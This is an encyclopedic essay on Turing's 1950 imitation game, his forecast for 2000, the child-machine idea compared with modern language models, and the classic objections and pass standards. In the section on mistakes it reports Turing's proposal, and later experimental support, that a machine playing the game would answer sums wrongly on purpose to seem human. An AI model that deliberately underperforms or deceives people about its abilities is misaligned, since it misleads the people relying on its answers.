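# Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" and its prediction for the year 2000

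## Turing's game, his prediction and his reasons for it

The Turing test is a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in October 1950, under the name "imitation game", in volume 59 of the philosophy journal *Mind*. In the same article he predicted how well computers would play the game in about fifty years. Programmers have entered machines in contests modelled on the game since 1991, and researchers have more recently tried it on large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. People argue about whether Turing's prediction came true and, as a separate question, whether a machine that succeeds in the game thinks.

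Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but within a paragraph replaced it with a question about a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from ordinary usage, the way to find out whether machines think would be an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

### The rules of the game

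Three people play the first form of the game. Player A is a man, player B is a woman, and player C, the interrogator, can be either. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, questions them, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.

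Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman. The interrogators' error rate in that first game, the man–woman baseline, is the only standard of comparison he named when he introduced the game. He called the hidden players "witnesses". This is a three-party test because the interrogator questions two witnesses, one human and one machine, and chooses between them.

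Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, reads Turing as saying that the machine imitates a human being of either sex, and that the man–woman game is part of how the test is scored. This fits the texts better than some commentators' conclusion that the machine must impersonate a woman because it takes over the man's part. A few pages after introducing the game, Turing restated it with a man in the part of B. Copeland also points to a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing described a machine that tries to pass for a man, without mentioning the woman.

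All answers are written, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator cannot judge by voice. Turing wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying that poetry is not one of its gifts. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but a slow and slightly wrong answer is what one would expect from a person.

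Turing conceded that the game is harder for the machine than for the human. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once on arithmetic, and a machine might do something that could be called thinking but still lose because it thinks so differently from a man. He replied that this need not worry anyone if a machine does play well. Copeland infers that Turing offered a criterion for thinking rather than a definition, since success might be enough to show that a machine thinks but failure would not show that it doesn't.

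### One computer in place of all machines

The only machines Turing allowed in the game were digital computers. A digital computer has a store, which holds data and instructions, an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as an addition, and a control, which makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order. Digital computers belong to the wider class of discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of wheel position and lever position, and anyone with the table can predict what the wheel will do.

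A digital computer can make the same prediction from the same kind of table, so with enough storage, enough speed and the right program it can mimic any discrete-state machine. Turing called this property universality. Because of it, he could ask whether one particular computer would play the game well with more storage, more speed and a suitable program, instead of asking whether some imaginable discrete-state machine would.

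This is also why he felt no need to test the computers of 1950. He was asking whether imaginable computers could do well, and the existing ones had very little storage. He measured storage capacity in binary digits, or bits, as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. The three-state wheel has a capacity of about 1.6 bits, and the computer at Manchester, where Turing worked, had about 165,000.

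### The two forecasts

The prediction about the game is one long sentence, and each of its clauses limits what Turing committed himself to.

Turing predicted that in "about fifty years' time", so about 2000, it would be possible to programme computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning. This is a weaker claim than that somebody would have written such a programme by then. The computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ (a billion) binary digits. Turing did not say how the interrogator should divide the five minutes between the witnesses. In the 1952 discussion he added that the judges should not be experts on machines.

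Turing expected machines to fool interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time, though people sometimes misread the last figure and report that he expected 70 per cent. In a three-party test, the error rate is the share of games in which the interrogator takes the machine for the human, or 100 per cent minus the share of right identifications. An interrogator who tossed a coin would have an error rate of 50 per cent, the chance level. At the forecast level of 30 per cent, interrogators would still do clearly better than chance. Whether Turing meant that level as a pass mark is disputed.

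Turing was much more cautious about a harder contest. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, recounts a BBC discussion from January 1952 in which the mathematician Max Newman asked about a match with "no questions barred". Turing thought a machine would have no chance for at least 100 years. This is compatible with his prediction for 2000 if five minutes with an average interrogator is a far easier test than an open-ended match, and the wording of his 1950 paper suggests he thought it was.

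His other forecast was about language and opinion. He thought the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected the use of words and educated opinion to change so much by the end of the century that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". No experiment with interrogators could confirm or refute this, because it could come true or fail however well machines played the game.

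Turing presented both forecasts as beliefs and defended publishing them. He wrote that conjectures do no harm as long as the author distinguishes them from proved facts, and that they help by suggesting lines of research. He may also have wanted to persuade his readers. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician quoted by Copeland, regarded the paper more as propaganda than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy, and remembered Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

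### Storage, and sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing gave his reasons in the paper's last section, after a long reply to objections, and opened it by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He offered two analogies. He suggested that most minds are like an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea that enters them causes a small disturbance and dies away. In a few minds one idea sets off a whole theory, as a neutron sets off a chain reaction in a large enough pile, and a machine might be made to do the same. The second analogy compares the mind to an onion. Whenever we explain some function of the mind mechanically, we say that this was only a skin and that the real mind lies further in, but there may be nothing inside the last skin. Turing described these passages as "recitations tending to produce belief". He thought that only the experiment at the end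 of the century could give his view satisfactory support.

In the meantime, Turing estimated how much storage the game would need. Guesses at the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, and believed that higher thinking used a very small part of the total and that visual impressions probably took up most of it. He would therefore be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because such an opponent could not draw on visual memories. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. His estimate is rough, since it takes an unmeasured fraction of a quantity for which the guesses varied by a factor of 100,000.

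Turing's requirement of a billion bits of storage was modest as engineering. A store of 10⁷ bits was already practicable in 1950, and he thought computers were fast enough, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and a home computer sold in 2000 could store far more. The iMacs that Apple (2000) announced that July had 64 megabytes of working memory, or 128 in the most expensive model, and disks of 7 to 30 gigabytes. The American university IUP (2000) set 64 megabytes of memory and a 2-gigabyte disk as the minimum for a workstation that autumn. Disks count here because Turing included magnetic tracks when he calculated the Manchester machine's storage. The disk in the cheapest iMac held 56 times what he had asked for, so a lack of storage on the scale he named would not explain a failure to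 make a computer play the game well in 2000.

Turing had said in advance that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate would produce 60,000 digits a day, which is about 22 million a year with no days off, and about 1.1 × 10⁹ in fifty years. Sixty programmers could therefore just about fill the store by hand in the time available, provided that "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". This calculation assumes that the finished program fills the whole store and that somebody has to write every digit of it. Turing wanted a faster method, and he proposed dropping the second assumption.

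### The child machine

Turing observed that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing the adult mind directly. He imagined the child's brain as something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If there is little mechanism, programmers can write it, and he assumed as a first approximation that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

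Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

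The simplest kind of teaching uses rewards and punishments. The machine is built so that whatever it did just before a punishment signal becomes less likely to recur, and whatever it did just before a reward becomes more likely. Turing noted that this presupposes no feelings in the machine. He also noted that if the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca", a recitation piece, by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. At one bit per signal and one signal a second, conveying 10⁹ bits would take nearly 32 years.

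The teacher therefore needs what Turing called "unemotional" channels for giving information and orders in a language, perhaps a symbolic one. Rewards and punishments can teach the machine to obey the language, after which far fewer of them are needed. Turing left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference. With such a system, the machine could derive an order from "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", and act on it. He was less concerned about giving the machine legs and eyes, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that teacher and pupil need only some means of communicating in both directions.

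He also thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and illustrated searching with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or draw numbers at random. The only answer is 81, so the orderly search finds it on the 31st try, and random drawing would usually take longer. But an orderly search may first have to cross an enormous stretch with no solutions. Turing supposed that many forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher, and when there are many solutions, a random search is likely to find one sooner. It also needs no record of what it has tried.

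Turing warned that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing used this contrast to answer Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He also expected learning to help a machine in the game, because learnt processes never give completely certain results and so should produce human-looking mistakes without special coaching.

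Turing had little practical evidence for all this. He reported that he had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland thinks he meant a machine that existed only on paper, which Turing had described in a 1948 report and had organised into a universal machine. In the BBC discussion Turing admitted that his machine learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which a machine that had learnt some things would pick up others that nobody had taught it.

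### The child machine and the language model

Large language models are the closest thing to an educated machine that has played the game. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes how Meta built one that later took part, Llama 3.1. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from 15.6 trillion tokens of text. In post-training, the team tunes it in several rounds to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers that people prefer.

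Much of this would have looked familiar to Turing. People write a comparatively short program, and training fills the blank sheets. Text serves as his unemotional channel and carries nearly all the information, while feedback carries little but shapes conduct. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to behave more successfully from a signal about the quality of its behaviour, descends directly from his idea of reward. When ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, named Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton as winners for founding that field, its announcement referred to the rewards and punishments in the 1950 paper. ACM also noted that, apart from a 1950s program that learnt checkers by playing itself, the approach made little progress until Barto and Sutton took it up in the early 1980s. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback in the second phase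 of ChatGPT's training. Meta's team preferred simpler methods, which fit the model to examples and to people's preferences between answers.

The snowball also has a counterpart in language models. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, points out that these models can learn to add numbers although nobody teaches them addition directly, and that the skill seems to appear abruptly once a model is large enough. He connects this with Turing's pile of critical size, but notes that part of the abruptness comes from the scoring, because a sum is marked right or wrong and near misses get no credit. Turing's remark about the teacher's ignorance of what happens inside the machine applies to modern machine learning without such a qualification. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, read it as an early statement of one of the field's central difficulties, which is that engineers can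 steer a model's development from outside while understanding only part of what the model comes to contain.

The first difference is the amount of schooling. Turing assumed that a machine would need about as much as a human child receives, but reading Llama's training text at one token a second, day and night, would take almost half a million years. Gonçalves also criticizes this inefficiency, and adds that the new machines use a great deal of energy, while Turing's model was the cortex of a child, which uses very little.

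The teaching also differs, because Turing's teacher and pupil communicate in both directions from the start, whereas a model in pre-training receives text that was not written for it and has nobody to question. Drechsler and Plump stress that developers first give a model broad abilities and then strengthen the behaviour they want, while a child acquires knowledge and manners together. Some researchers now propose training models the way a child learns. At the end of his paper, Turing suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or with the best sense organs money could buy, so that a teacher could point to things and name them in English. He recommended trying both. Llama's developers started with language alone and added image and speech recognition in later experiments.

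The other obvious difference is size. At 16 bits per parameter, the format that *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) used for two smaller Llama models, 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 810 gigabytes. That is about 6,500 times Turing's figure, which was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine. Llama's size doesn't show how small a successful program could be, so it doesn't follow that Turing was wrong by a factor of 6,500. Nobody designed Llama to be the smallest program that could hold a five-minute conversation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, about a quarter of its training text was mathematics and reasoning and another 17 per cent was computer code, and a witness in the game has little need of either.

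## Nine objections to thinking machines and Turing's replies

Turing gave about eleven of his paper's 28 pages to objections, and some of the opponents were people he knew. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, reads the paper as essentially a reply to three of them: the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson.

### Souls, fear, nerves and telepathy

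According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted no part of this, but he replied in theological terms. He argued that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could likewise give one to a machine. The machine's builders would no more usurp God's power than parents do by having children. This reply answers people who think a machine with a soul is impossible, but not believers who think God could give machines souls and has chosen not to.

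The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot exist. Turing suspected that this feeling made the theological objection popular, and that it was strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking most. He suggested that people who felt this way seek consolation in the transmigration of souls, and he did not try to refute them. Fear is not evidence about what machines can do, but Turing did not discuss here whether the consequences would be dreadful.

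The argument from continuity holds that a digital computer could not predict exactly what a brain will do, because the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine and a small error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. Turing replied that the game does not require exact prediction. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. If an interrogator asks for pi, a digital computer can pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 in 55 per cent of cases, and the interrogator will find it very hard to tell the computer from the analyser. The reply is sound for the game, since a witness only has to be plausible and need not match a particular person, but it does not show that a brain is as easy to approximate as an analyser.

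Turing thought the argument from extrasensory perception was "quite a strong one". He called the evidence for telepathy overwhelming, though he wished he could discredit it. In his example, the human witness is a good telepath, and the interrogator asks both witnesses for the suits of 400 hidden cards. The man gets 130 right, while the computer guesses and gets 104, close to the 100 expected by chance, so the interrogator can tell them apart. Turing's remedy was to put the witnesses in a "telepathy-proof room".

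This objection depends on telepathy being real, and the evidence for telepathy did not hold up. Turing named no experiments, but the best known at the time were J. B. Rhine's card tests in America and Samuel Soal's in London. Other laboratories could not reliably repeat Rhine's results, and in 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had manipulated his data.

### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

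The mathematical objection rests on proofs that machines have limits. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing preferred a theorem of his own because it concerns machines directly. He did not spell out the proof in *Mind*, but the idea is that for any computer M with unlimited storage that answers yes-or-no questions, one can describe a second machine, D, that works out how M would answer "Will D ever say 'Yes'?" D then says "Yes" if M's answer is "No", and never says "Yes" if M's answer is "Yes". So M must either answer wrongly or not answer at all.

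An onlooker who knows that M never makes a mistake can deduce that M will give no answer. D will therefore wait forever, so the right answer is "No", which the onlooker seems to know but M cannot give.

Turing's short reply was that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He admitted that catching a machine out gives people a real feeling of superiority, but he thought the feeling mattered little because people often give wrong answers themselves. They also beat only one machine at a time, and another machine may well answer the question that the first could not.

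Polanyi had pressed the Gödel argument at a seminar in Manchester on 27 October 1949. According to the surviving notes, by Turing and others, in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Max Newman answered that a definite rule produces Gödel's unprovable statements, so a machine can produce them too. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper. His first point does not settle the argument, because a machine that adds such statements to its axioms is still a machine, and there is still a statement it cannot prove.

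The philosopher J. R. Lucas revived the objection in 1961. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he argued that Gödel's theorem shows that the human mind is not a computer. If Lucas was right, no machine could have all of a human's cognitive abilities, even in principle. The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a more careful version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in steps. Suppose some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is then sound too, so I know that its Gödel sentence is true. If I am F, then F′ should be able to prove anything I can work out from that assumption, but it cannot prove this sentence. So I am not F, whatever F is.

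The weak step is "I know that I am sound". Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's theorem shows a person only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows how to check this for a system complicated enough to reproduce a human mathematician. Even a logician as great as Gottlob Frege tried to found arithmetic on a system that turned out to be contradictory.

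Rucker (2020), a computer scientist, thinks Putnam's reply is still the best. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines*, thinks it can be answered, at least by an intuitionist, who equates mathematical truth with provability. That is a narrow basis for a conclusion about all human minds. Putnam's reply is close to Turing's own, but Putnam identifies the missing proof as a proof of our consistency, which no one has supplied.

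### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

At the same seminar Polanyi argued that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not, and Gonçalves traces Turing's "argument from informality of behaviour" to this exchange. The argument starts from the premise, which Turing accepted, that nobody can write down what a person should do in every possible situation. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a faulty signal may show both. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some new difficulty later.

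Turing disagreed with the conclusion of the argument from informality of behaviour. It holds that a man who regulated his life by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, that there are no such rules, and that men are therefore not machines. This is like arguing that a street must be dry because it has not rained. Turing also suspected that people were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can know and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If people obeyed no laws of behaviour, they would not be machines. But the lack of complete rules of conduct is no evidence that there are no such laws, and scientists can never say they have searched long enough to be sure that none exist.

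To support this point, Turing described a program he had put on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and he allowed a thousand years for the attempt. At one reply every two seconds, an observer would collect about 16 billion replies in that time, or roughly one for every 600,000 possible questions. An observer can therefore fail to find the laws of a small machine that certainly has them. Turing had told Polanyi in 1949 that "we are in the same position as regards the brain".

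This reply refutes the objection, but it gives no positive reason to think that a computer could follow whatever laws govern a brain. It also doesn't answer a more practical version of the objection, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made from the 1960s onwards, that programmers would never manage to put common sense into explicit rules. The child machine was a way around that difficulty, because its teachers would not have to write the rules.

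### Lady Lovelace and the spanning tree

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree quoted her in a 1949 book to support his protest against the phrase "electronic brain". He thought the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. Turing's fuller answer to Lovelace was machines that learn. Gonçalves finds no mention of learning in Turing's remarks on machine intelligence before November 1946, when a newspaper interviewed Turing alongside Hartree, and infers that Hartree's criticism helped turn Turing towards the idea.

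Turing's shorter answer was that Lovelace's claim reflected the evidence available to her. Hartree had allowed that someone might one day build a machine that learns. If some discrete-state machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program, because it was universal.

Turing also considered the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new". He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching or come from following well-known principles. He preferred a version he could test, that machines never take us by surprise, and reported that they surprised him constantly, mostly because he calculated in a hurry and took risks. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind presented with a fact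 sees all its consequences at once. He was right about the fallacy, but surprise is poor evidence of originality, since even a blown fuse can surprise an engineer. Turing expected his critic to reply that such surprises came from his own creative mental act and were no credit to the machine.

A result that is new to everybody makes a better test. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented one on 23 November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. A linear-time algorithm finds it in a time proportional to the size of the network, and a deterministic one makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that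 used randomness and a deterministic one that took n × α(n) steps. The factor α(n), the inverse Ackermann function, grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could store. Removing this factor had been a major open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife, also a theorist, had worked on it for about two years.

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

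If a person had found this algorithm, nobody would hesitate to call it new. Nobody knew the algorithm beforehand, so nobody could have ordered the machine to perform it. Turing's critic would have credited the creative act to the people involved, but here they have declined the credit. One can still object that people chose the problem and that the model had learnt from human mathematics. The same is true of most doctoral students, which was Turing's point about the planted seed. A critic who still denies that the model originated anything has to argue that originality requires a conscious act, which is a different objection.

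### Strawberries, mistakes and other disabilities

Many people told Turing that machines might do everything he had mentioned but would never do some other thing. His examples include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. People seldom gave reasons. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Much of the narrowness came from a lack of storage, and he thought the complaint that machines cannot behave in many different ways was just a complaint about their storage capacity.

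The oddest item on the list is the inability to make mistakes. In one version of this objection, an interrogator could identify the machine by setting it sums, because it would always get them right. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would get some sums wrong on purpose. The addition in his sample exchange, which comes out 100 too low, may be an example. Later experiments with language models supported the tactic, because ignorance and errors did make a witness seem human.

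Turing also thought that the claim confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition have no such faults and so never make mistakes in this sense. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the machine's output, which a machine can produce even when it is working perfectly. It might repeatedly type "0 = 1", or it might generalise from evidence, as people do, and sometimes get the wrong result. A language model can likewise state a falsehood without any mechanical or electrical fault.

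Turing gave a similar answer to the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. When a machine is solving an equation, the equation is its subject matter, at least to the people using it. In the same sense, a machine is its own subject matter when it helps write its own programs or predicts the effect of changing its own structure.

Gonçalves suggests that the game between the man and the woman was a reply to a claim about what machines cannot do. Jefferson had said that sex hormones introduce peculiarities into behaviour, and that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". A player who passes for the other sex in writing shows that such behaviour can be learnt. The idea is attractive, but Turing did not mention the tortoise in the paper.

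Turing's reply answers the bare assertion that a machine can never do X, but it does not show that a machine can do any particular X. Only a machine doing it could show that. For some abilities, even a demonstration would not satisfy the objector. If an engineer explains the mechanism by which a machine might be friendly, the objector replies that a mere mechanism is not real friendliness. Turing concluded that these objections are often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

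### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson made that argument in his Lister Oration, a lecture in London on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. He said a mechanism could artificially signal pleasure or grief, "an easy contrivance", but could not feel them. He also said that talk of wireless valves thinking might make us "despair of language", a line quoted in the introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). When *The Times* asked Turing for a comment, he said he saw no reason to draw the line at sonnets, and added that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's poem.

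In the paper Turing took the argument more seriously. He replied that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of a man, which is solipsism. He wrote that this may be the most logical view, but that people normally adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to prefer the convention and to accept a test that examiners already used to find out whether a student understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion".

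Turing imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these an easy contrivance.

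The charge of solipsism proves less than Turing wanted. We don't have to be other people to reasonably believe that they feel things, because they have bodies and brains like ours, came into the world the same way, and talk as we do. A machine resembles us only in how it talks, so someone can treat people and machines differently without being a solipsist. Turing's reply does establish that good answers under questioning are evidence, of the kind we rely on when we examine people. He did not deny that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he thought we could answer his question about the game without solving it.

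In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that even perfect answers would not show that a machine understands. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, the man produces replies that they cannot tell from a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

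The best reply is that the man is only one part of the system. He corresponds to the control of Turing's computer, and nobody claimed that the control understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand. But he would then be carrying out a process in his head without any insight into it, and his sincere report in English that he knows no Chinese would be evidence about him, not about the process. The picture of a man with a book is also misleading about scale. Working through the largest Llama 3.1 by hand, at one arithmetic operation a second, he would need more than 25,000 years to produce one token. The reply shows that Searle's argument is not a proof, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

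Ned Block's machine, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is harder to defend as a thinker. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation of a given length. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It would do very well in the game, but all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers. Turing had thought of a miniature version, taking Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

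No one could build Block's machine. If an interrogator types 100 words in five minutes and has only ten sensible choices for each, the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Turing allowed his computer 10⁹ bits of storage. Any real machine that converses convincingly under free questioning must therefore use a method that needs far less storage than looking up whole conversations.

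Block wanted to show that intelligent behaviour is not the same thing as intelligence, and a conceivable machine is enough for that, even if nobody could build it. How much this damages Turing depends on what success in the game is supposed to show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* distinguishes several views. On the behaviourist view, which Searle attributed to the test, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, and Block's example counts directly against this. On the inductive view, which James Moor defended in 1976, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Block's machine does little to weaken that evidence, because it would be too big for the universe.

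## What counts as success, and the contests of 1991 to 2019

Turing never explicitly said how often a machine must fool interrogators to succeed. People can therefore agree about the result of an experiment but disagree about whether the machine passed. They use three standards, and a machine can pass by one and fail by another on the same games.

### Three standards of success

Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think? A report on Turing test experiments at the Royal Society*, treat the forecast level as a pass mark, so that a machine must cause wrong identifications in more than 30 per cent of its five-minute games to pass. Turing gave these numbers in a sentence predicting how well computers would play in about fifty years, and that sentence does not mention passing.

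Copeland thinks Warwick and Shah have confused a forecast with a criterion. In *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* (2014), he points out that Turing expected computers to fool 30 per cent of judges by 2000 but did not expect one to pass before 2050. Turing therefore cannot have thought that fooling 30 per cent was passing. The later date comes from the 1952 BBC discussion, so the argument holds only if Turing had the same test in mind on both occasions. The wording of the 1950 sentence supports Copeland even without the later date.

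The five minutes of questioning may also be part of the forecast. Hugh Loebner, who founded an annual contest, and the psychologist Robert Epstein take this view in HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*. By then, judges in Loebner's contest had 25 minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, use the chance level as their standard. If interrogators choose the machine as the human half the time, they cannot tell it from a person. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends the same standard in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). This standard has the clearest meaning of the three, but only in a three-party test. In a two-party test, an interrogator who calls every witness human is wrong about the machine 100 per cent of the time, however it behaves. A small or careless experiment may also fail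 to find a difference that exists, so Jones and Bergen included a weak chatbot to check that their interrogators could catch a machine at all.

Copeland prefers the man–woman baseline, as do Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. On this standard, a machine succeeds if interrogators err as often as they do when a man imitates a woman. The comparison allows for the interrogators' skill, since gullible interrogators will raise both error rates. Its drawback is that it requires a second set of games. The standard can also be undemanding. If men fooled interrogators in only 20 per cent of games, a machine could succeed without reaching the level Turing forecast.

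Suppose that interrogators mistake a machine for the human in 35 of 100 three-party games, and that they err in 45 of 100 games between a man and a woman. Warwick and Shah would pass the machine. Jones and Bergen would fail it, because interrogators who were guessing would make 35 or fewer errors in less than one experiment in 500. Copeland would also fail it, but with less confidence, because even if the machine were as good as the men at fooling interrogators, chance would produce a gap of ten games or more about one time in seven.

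### The jury of 1952

In the BBC discussion, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury that questions one hidden witness at a time, in a two-party test. Each jury judges "quite a number of times", and the witness is sometimes a man, so jurors cannot safely answer "machine" every time. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, according to the summary in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. This gives Warwick and Shah some support, since a third of a jury is arguably a considerable proportion. Turing suggested calling successful machines "Grade A" to avoid begging the question of whether they think.

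The jurors may say anything they like. Copeland thinks Turing excluded experts on machines to avoid putting the computer at an unfair disadvantage. Gonçalves sees the exclusion as a light-hearted challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority, since if they were right, an ordinary person ought to be able to pick out the machine.

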